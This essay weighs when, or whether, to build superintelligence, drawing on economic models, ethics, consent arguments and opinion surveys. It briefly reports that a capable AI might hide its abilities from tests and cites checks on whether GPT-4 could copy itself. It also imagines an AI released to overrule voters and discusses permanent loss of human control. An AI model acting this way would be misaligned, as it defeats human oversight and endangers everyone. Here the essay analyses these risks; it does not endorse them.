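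The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, but building superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone at once, including healthy children and people who had refused. Haggstrom accepts that unanimous agreement is too much to ask for but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Yudkowsky similarly complains that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want their families to run this risk.

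Haggstrom also fears that politicians and AI companies will treat the paper as advice despite its disclaimers. His complaint that it recommends rushing isn't quite fair, since Bostrom's models often favour a delay of several years. But the surgery analogy is much easier to remember than the conditions attached to it.

### How productive is safety research?

The answer in Bostrom's table changes in almost every row because each row assumes a different rate of safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models what a government can promise about AI when it doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research brings.

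Gan's model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A leading company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, safety research gets 5 per cent of the computing power, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Catastrophe here means that people lose control of AI for good, whether or not anyone dies.

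The government wants to meet two conditions. The danger from each of three companies must never exceed about 1.6 per cent a month, and no advance may come more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would then catch up. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. In Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both conditions.

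One policy that can work is to do safety research before developing the AI further. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original 18-month plan with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the central case, but customers get no AI services for 30 months. Their loss over five years is limited to 13 per cent of the value they would have received at full speed, because services return at full strength after the gap. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as in the central case, it could keep the risk at 8 per cent with a version of the policy in which customers lose as little as 4.1 per cent of that value.

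The loss from delay looks small for such a large fall in risk, but most of the important numbers are judgments. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent, the number of companies and the rival's one-year lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, which is the group's guess about a strict system of risk limits. He chose other inputs for illustration, including how fast computing power grows and how much a more capable AI speeds up research. He points out that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk would not change how productive research has to be, as long as the government tightened the ceiling in proportion.

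Gan's central case is optimistic about safety research by Bostrom's standards. Research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of the later danger each month, or about 64 per cent a year. At that rate, and with Bostrom's 2.5 per cent mortality, someone facing a 75 per cent risk would want to wait nearly four years, but the rival in Gan's model limits the wait to one year. If safety research is this productive, ordinary deaths are a weak reason to hurry, and competition limits the delay much more.

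If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing AI development increase the risk of catastrophe, because a company that moves more slowly runs each dangerous system for longer before it reaches the end of the period. In Gan's scenario, a rule reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan's results also count against Bostrom's advice to pause late. In Bostrom's basic models a finished system is harmless until its launch, but Gan assumes that running a powerful system is dangerous even while development is paused. If development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. Waiting until about the ninth month becomes best if research productivity triples over the period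 and half of the early findings stop being useful. Even then, the later pause lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an early one. By about the seventeenth month, a pause does more harm than good.

Which of them is right depends on whether companies can safely study a very capable system, and on how much today's safety research will help with later systems. If companies can study it safely and today's research will soon be out of date, it makes sense to pause once the system exists. Otherwise, it makes more sense to slow down before building it.

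### Can faster growth make people safer?

Other technologies besides advanced AI could end civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the idea of a "time of perils", which Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord put forward. In this view, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI have made the present unusually dangerous, and humanity will either become secure or perish. Halting technological development would leave the existing weapons in place, though people often take the danger as a reason to slow it down.

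In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe two ways faster growth could make people safer. It could speed up the arrival of protective technology, such as vaccines that stop any engineered virus. It could also make societies rich enough to spend more on safety, much as countries often clean up their air once they can afford to.

Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction until someone invents a defence, which would take 100 years at the present pace. The total risk would be about 18 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed the same, the defence would arrive in 50 years and the total risk would be about 10 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

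When the danger comes from the act of invention, however, doing the same risky experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, according to a passage from the paper reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If doing them faster makes each one more dangerous, the total risk rises. The safest growth rate then has an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

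Building superintelligence looks like an experiment of this second kind, and haste probably makes it more dangerous because hurried companies have less time to test. The argument is therefore strong against halting all technological progress but much weaker against pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing its development without ending it. Vaccines and other defences could keep improving while the largest AI projects waited, though more slowly without the most capable AI. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove that risk completely, a two-year delay adds only about 0.2 percentage points of risk. The delay would make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

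## Why is the comparison so hard to make?

The best policy in Jones's and Bostrom's models ranges from launching superintelligence today to never building it, depending on the inputs. Research could reduce the uncertainty about some inputs, such as how fast safety work lowers the risk. Others depend on ethical questions that no experiment will answer, such as whether people who don't exist yet should count.

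### Probabilities nobody can measure

Every estimate of the existential risk from AI is a judgment, because there is no record of what happened to other civilisations that built superintelligence. An insurer estimating the risk of a house fire, by contrast, can count past fires. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Other experts give figures near zero. A good record of forecasting elections wouldn't show which of them is right about an event that can happen only once.

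Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem when they wondered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, though in their report, dated the year after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, asked for more research, and released the model. The physicists were better placed because they had equations for how nuclei react, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

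Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's surgery analogy, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. But he argues that current tests can't show this, because they can't cover every situation the system will meet, and a clever enough system could hide its abilities. His standard therefore amounts to a ban on the most capable systems until someone invents better tests.

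People can often decide without a precise figure. If the cutoff for acceptable risk is 5 per cent, someone who thinks the risk is between 10 and 50 per cent should stop, and someone who thinks it is between 0.1 and 2 per cent should go ahead. The uncertainty matters to people whose range includes the cutoff. They can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a number, because anyone who builds the AI is acting as if the risk is low enough.

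The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continuing to develop AI. He put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

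The risks may not be independent, however. If the danger depends mainly on how hard alignment is, each safe release is some evidence that alignment is fairly easy. But this evidence is weak as long as the systems released so far couldn't have taken over even if they had tried.

### Gains and dangers that rise together

More capable AI can do both more good and more harm, so estimating the benefits and the risk separately and then combining them can give the wrong answer.

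Suppose AI has an even chance of turning out modest or powerful. Modest AI is harmless and raises everyone's welfare by 5 per cent. Powerful AI doubles welfare if it works but has a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone. The average gain is 52.5 per cent and the average risk is 30 per cent. Someone who combined these averages would expect 0.7 × 1.525, or 107 per cent of present welfare, and would build the AI. The correct calculation takes each case in turn:

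0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.925

Building it would lower expected welfare by 7.5 per cent, because the doubling is possible only if the risk is 60 per cent.

The remedy is to forecast whole scenarios and estimate the gains and dangers of each separately, but few forecasters do this. For example, the economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent growth after rapid AI progress combines the gains from AI with some allowance for catastrophe.

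Better tests would help too. If developers could tell which kind of AI they had before using it, they could use the modest kind and shelve the powerful one. Expected welfare would then be 0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 1, or 102.5 per cent of today's.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Some possible outcomes are so large that they outweigh everything else in the comparison. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by developing slowly. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for about a century, every second's delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. Simulating minds on computers could raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

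Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If their resources last a billion years, 1 per cent of their value equals 10 million years of use. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

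The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss caused by delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), most writers now use it to mean the loss caused by extinction.

Bostrom's conclusion was less clear if only people already alive count. If none of them would live to see other galaxies settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it wouldn't outweigh every other concern. If new medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to see that happen, there would be reason to want speed as well as safety. Bostrom explored this possibility in 2026.

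Numbers this large are hard to use sensibly. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, but 10 billion if we instead count 10¹⁶ future people, which Bostrom considers a conservative figure for Earth alone. With some larger estimates of the future population, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so nobody could live by such calculations. Philosophers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, however unlikely he is to exist.

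The promise of a cosmic utopia can also justify recklessness. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of settling other galaxies without superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance with it, but superintelligence kills everyone the other 80 per cent of the time. If only the size of the future population matters, building it looks about 20 times better, and the 8 billion people who would probably die barely change the result.

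One reply, based on Bostrom's 2003 argument, is that if humanity could build superintelligence later at better odds, waiting would be better still. The gamble therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks this is the last chance. Häggström prefers to leave out the distant future, which he calls an "impractical detour". He thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

### Are AI companies making this gamble?

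Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears that utilitarians at AI companies might take such a gamble. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), he argues that many people at these companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which holds that the best action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. On this view, if AI systems could get far more pleasure than people from the same resources, it might be best to give them everything, even if people died out.

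Hendrycks cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He also cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a future where AI systems receive 99.99 per cent of resources and people receive the rest.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if forced to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of a vast, happy population of AI systems. If voters decided to keep people in control of society, for example, an employee who thought this a tragic waste might release an AI system capable of overruling the voters.

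The evidence that this thinking guides AI companies is thin. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and much of the rest is about marriages and shared houses. Two of the writers quoted as sympathetic to AI control have worked at a think tank, and one of them was comparing AI with a human dictator. Hendrycks doesn't identify any decision that a company made for utilitarian reasons.

More ordinary motives could explain the same behaviour. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that some developers do want AI to replace humanity, but he also mentioned the desire to make money and the belief that somebody else will build it if they don't. Either of these last two motives could make a company hurry without any philosophical reason.

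Utilitarians can also answer that risking extinction in this way is bad by their own standard. An AI that escaped control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and it might feel nothing. A universe full of unfeeling machines would have no value to a utilitarian, so she has strong reason to insist on solving alignment first. This answers the charge of haste well, but it is less reassuring about what she would do if she became convinced that AI was both happy and reliable while most people still wanted to remain in charge.

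Hendrycks suggests an alternative called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those a person is more closely connected to. This allows a parent to put her child before a stranger, and people to put humanity before machines. But it also makes distant foreigners count for less, which is awkward in a rule for a technology that endangers everyone.

### Whose lives count?

People who agree on the probabilities can still reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they count possible future people. Suppose humanity can build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or wait ten years and lower the risk to 5 per cent. Suppose also that if it works, nobody dies of disease or old age. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during the wait.

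| | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from AI | 10% | 5% |
| People alive today who would die waiting | 0 | 620 million |
| People alive today expected to benefit | 7.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Expected future lives, out of a possible 10¹⁶ | 9,000 trillion | 9,500 trillion |

Building now is better on the person-affecting view, because about 190 million more of the people alive today can expect to benefit, but waiting is better by 500 trillion lives on the impersonal view.

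The choice reverses at far fewer than 10¹⁶ future people. Five per cent of 3.8 billion is 190 million, so if each future life counts as much as one person's benefit today, 3.8 billion future people are enough to cancel the advantage of building now. About that many children will be born in the next 30 years. Someone can therefore favour waiting without giving any weight to people born in other galaxies or after this century.

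Both views have consequences that few people accept. Almost any large decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view therefore gives little reason to consider how our choices affect people not yet conceived. A policy that made life in 2150 miserable but still worth living would harm nobody, because without it different people would have been born. The impersonal view can require letting hundreds of millions of living people die for the sake of people who may never exist.

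In reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the person-affecting view as possibly one caucus in a "moral parliament". In this imagined parliament, each ethical view gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the members bargain. If the views were averaged instead, 500 trillion future lives would determine the result even if the impersonal view had only 1% of the weight.

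In the example, the two sides could reach a deal. The impersonal members lose almost nothing by waiting ten years and gain a great deal of safety. The person-affecting members might agree to wait in return for a large programme of medical research with narrower AI. If the programme prevented about a third of the deaths during the wait, people alive today could expect to do as well as if humanity had built superintelligence at once.

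### What can't be undone

A cure that arrives in 2045 instead of 2035 can still help everyone alive at the time, but after extinction nobody can try again. When people expect to learn more, it is often worth giving up some benefit now to avoid a step they can't reverse. But delay is just as irreversible for those who die before the cure arrives.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might have disastrous uses. Each sector can switch separately, though some won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, may be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning.

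In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If it does, it comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The yearly damage in those sectors is one to five times what they produce. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and by their formula the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40.

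A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, so the sectors where the technology could do least harm switch first and the others wait. A sector that adopts at the start has only a 0.5 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of getting stuck within a year, but the damage would last for ever. The technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

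A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing technology suffers more. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. But if the technology does less damage than it produces in output, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The two economists suggest taxing its use in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

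The timings depend on inputs chosen for illustration, and the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people learn mostly by using AI, some early adoption is worth the risk. Their model also excludes explosive growth, because the growth rate has to stay below the discount rate of 4 per cent.

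Its greatest limitation here is that it deals with adoption rather than development. Keeping AI out of schools and hospitals does little to protect against a superintelligence that escapes from its developer's data centre. That would require slowing development, before any other sector starts using the system.

### The worst case of doing nothing

Many people think such a danger calls for precaution. Governments agreed on a version of the precautionary principle for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures to prevent it. A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome may be.

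Both rules seem to favour not building superintelligence if life would otherwise stay roughly as it is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that there is no "risk-free baseline". Without superintelligence, people go on dying of old age and disease, and a nuclear war or an engineered virus might still kill everyone. If both options could end in extinction, maximin doesn't favour either one.

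Aaronson defends his 2 per cent by arguing that AI might save humanity from other dangers. In his essay on timing, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such estimate "very speculative". If the other dangers carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, they would add up to about 9.5 per cent over a century, which is a reason to build safe superintelligence eventually but not to hurry.

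Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* puts the death toll of inaction much higher. The essay accepts that superintelligence may one day destroy everyone, but argues for building it because stopping could soon lead to more than a billion deaths. About a billion people die from all causes every 16 years, so for the figure to hold, superintelligence would have to prevent almost every death in the world for that long. Narrower AI would also have to prevent hardly any of those deaths, yet some of the essay's own examples of medical progress, such as AlphaFold, are narrow systems. The essay argues that a ban on superintelligence would hold back other AI too, which is more plausible for general models than for systems like AlphaFold.

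The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin more narrowly in 2006, using conditions he took from John Rawls. He argued that the rule makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, when the riskier options could end in disaster, and when people care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees them. Advanced AI comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for a healthy person in a rich country, but not for someone with a fatal illness, because the cautious option guarantees her very little and a cure would be worth a great deal to her.

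### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas a company that releases a more powerful AI doesn't ask the 8 billion people it may endanger. Franzen reports that Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned, saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives".

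The heads of AI companies would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, so they have some reason to be careful. But they also stand to gain far more money and power than other people if the AI works, so the gamble can be attractive to them even when it is bad for everyone else.

In medicine, informed consent means a patient can refuse treatment. Häggström recognises that giving everyone on Earth such a veto over new technology would have stopped much of the progress that made people richer. He wants collective consent instead, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought neither condition held.

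Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. Under their "Risk Compensation Principle", governments should consider compensating people for being exposed to a danger, especially when nobody could compensate them afterwards because they would be dead. But Bostrom and his colleagues also warn that innovators might give up useful experiments if they had to pay for every risk they created and got no reward for the wider benefits.

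Nobody could afford to compensate everyone in advance for a risk this large. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for a 1 per cent risk, compensating 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output. The money would have to come from the gains from AI, which could be large enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year.

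Sharing the gains would make the gamble fairer, but it wouldn't replace consent, just as a surgeon who operates on a woman against her will can't make that right by paying her.

People who favour speed can reply that the sick and the poor never consented to delay. A woman dying of motor neurone disease might accept a high risk from superintelligence in return for a chance of a cure, and a pause would take that chance away without her consent. The view that failing to save someone is less bad than killing her does little to answer this objection, because a government that imposes a pause is stopping other people from trying to save her.

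A better answer is that her consent covers only the risk to herself. She may take an experimental drug that could kill her, but not one that might also kill everyone in her street. She therefore has a strong claim to faster clinical trials and to medical AI that endangers nobody else, but a much weaker one to superintelligence. The same is true of poor people, who could gain a great deal from money and medicines that rich countries already have.

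A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it would have its own problems. Young children couldn't take part, though they have the most years to lose. Häggström's proposed "solid majority" of the world's population is hard to define. A simple majority would let 51 per cent of people risk the lives of the other 49 per cent, while a two-thirds rule would let a minority delay treatments that most people wanted. Billions of people also live under governments that wouldn't let them vote freely.

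## What trade would the public and AI researchers accept?

Surveys give some idea of how people might vote on advanced AI, but most measure hopes and fears separately. Very few measure what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a particular benefit, which is the number Jones and Bostrom try to calculate.

### Researchers who see both extremes

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023 they asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as extinction.

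Sixty-four per cent gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and one as bad as extinction. About 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome.

The researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent, almost the same as Jones's 4.9 per cent cutoff for acceptable risk from AI that brings 10 per cent growth but does not lengthen lives. On those assumptions, a typical researcher should see the risks and benefits as roughly balanced.

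Grace and colleagues also asked separate groups for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The estimates in the last row ought to be no higher than those in the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Wording had a far larger effect in a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

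The survey's question about speed came closest to asking about a trade. Asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 per cent of respondents chose faster than in 2023, 35 per cent slower and 27 per cent the same. These answers don't show how much risk respondents would accept, since someone who wants faster progress may think that speed hardly affects the risk. Respondents were less divided on safety research, which 70 per cent wanted society to prioritise more.

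Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and forecasts of this kind can change quickly. In a similar survey in 2022, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, but a year later the date was 2047.

### Newer surveys of experts

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a more recent survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which a team at University College London concluded that few were concerned about an existential threat. When the team asked an open question about researchers' worries, only 3 per cent mentioned such a threat. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that Grace and colleagues got higher figures because they supplied the scenario to respondents.

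That may be part of the reason, but the two results are compatible. A homeowner asked what worries her about her house will probably mention damp, even if she also thinks a fire is possible and pays for insurance. Researchers may likewise mention misinformation first because it is already happening.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts estimated how likely various kinds of harm were to become catastrophic. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, was 21.5 per cent, according to PPC Land. That figure includes misuse by people and catastrophes that aren't existential, so it can't be compared with the 5 per cent.

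*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

### Hopes for medicine, fears about work

In most countries, more people are mainly worried about AI than mainly excited about it. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in Italy and the United States.

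Medicine is the most popular use of AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic (2026) reports that when respondents picked their three biggest hopes for AI, 48 per cent included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Only 23 per cent included making life easier. The most common fears were job loss (64 per cent) and people becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56 per cent).

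Hopes for cures don't make people confident about AI in medicine today. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found Americans divided about AI's impact on health care, while more saw it doing harm than good in education and in their daily lives. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People can fear job losses and still want AI to take over some of their tasks, as many American workers do.

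The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The survey distinguished "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, from "superhuman" AI, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents rated reasons for and against developing each.

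| Reason | For or against | Called it a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | For expert-level AI | 83% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | For expert-level AI | 65% |
| Mass unemployment | Against expert-level AI | 61% |
| Abundance and an end to scarcity | For superintelligence | 66% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | For superintelligence | 58% |
| Possible human extinction | Against superintelligence | 66% |

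At least 32 per cent of respondents must have agreed both that abundance is a good reason to build superintelligence and that extinction is a good reason not to. Their answers don't show which reason they would act on.

Ending ageing and death, the benefit that justifies the highest risks in Bostrom's calculations, was much less popular than curing diseases. Some people may doubt that it is possible, or may not want to live for centuries.

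### What the 64 per cent wanted

A widely quoted figure from the same poll, that 64 per cent of Americans want superintelligence held back, combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent said development should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The second group might accept superintelligence if the risk were low enough, but the first apparently would not.

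Nearly half of the 64 per cent oppose ever developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) omits this when it uses the figure as evidence that people want superintelligence delayed until it is demonstrably safe.

The institute released the poll alongside its public call for a ban. The poll's description of superintelligence mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks", but respondents also read that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level AI to superintelligence, which may have made some of them more cautious. Only 16 per cent wanted development to continue at a normal commercial pace or as quickly as possible, so a more neutral description would probably not have raised that share to a majority.

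Among people who scored well on the institute's quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent wanted superintelligence held back or never built, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But 46 per cent of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development of advanced AI.

The alternative on offer can change the answer completely. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, who chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

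| Choice | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Campaigners could truthfully cite 63 per cent support for a ban among these voters, and opponents could cite 21 per cent. The ban would have applied only to systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Most voters seem to want safeguards and would accept a temporary ban if the alternative were no rules.

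The standards they prefer would require guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that superintelligence would stay under control. If a regulator insisted on a guarantee, the standards would amount to a ban until someone could provide one. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show that they control it, though the question did not include anything that voters would lose by waiting.

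Australian polls also differ. In October 2025, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65 per cent of 3,543 people held that view. Three months later, Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that 46 per cent of 2,010 Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Roy Morgan's two answers, that AI creates more problems than it solves or that it solves more than it creates, add up to 100 per cent, so people who thought the good and bad effects were about equal had to pick one.

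### How bad is extinction?

The models' results depend heavily on whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths of everyone alive. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to test ordinary people's views on this. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

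More people die in the first step, but only the second ends humanity's future, so someone who thinks the second step makes the greater difference finds extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly gave some of the 1,251 British and 855 American participants a different version.

| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
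| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and good future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to think first of the victims. When the victims were zebras, more participants considered the loss of the species. The last version described a future without war, crime or sadness, and said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. It raised the share from 37 to 77 per cent among 196 Oxford students.

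Promising people a wonderful future could therefore make them more cautious about AI, because they would have more to lose. But participants in the experiment could reach that future simply by surviving. They didn't have to choose between an ordinary future and a gamble on a much better one, so their answers don't show whether they would risk extinction for utopia.

People do not put preventing extinction ahead of everything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction from any cause was this century. The median answer was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese. They said the risk would have to be 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority.

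When asked only about the risk of human extinction, 63 per cent of the American group agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority. But when a second group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in a study of another 1,000 Americans. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. This lowered the extinction risk these participants required for top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave preventing extinction no more priority over other issues than before. A short course in expected value didn't change people's priorities either. Most people apparently don't decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes,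 so an expected-value model is a poor guide to what they would accept.

### Asking for a price

The most direct evidence comes from an Australian survey of 933 people. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist who worked on the survey, uses the survey to argue for stricter regulation.

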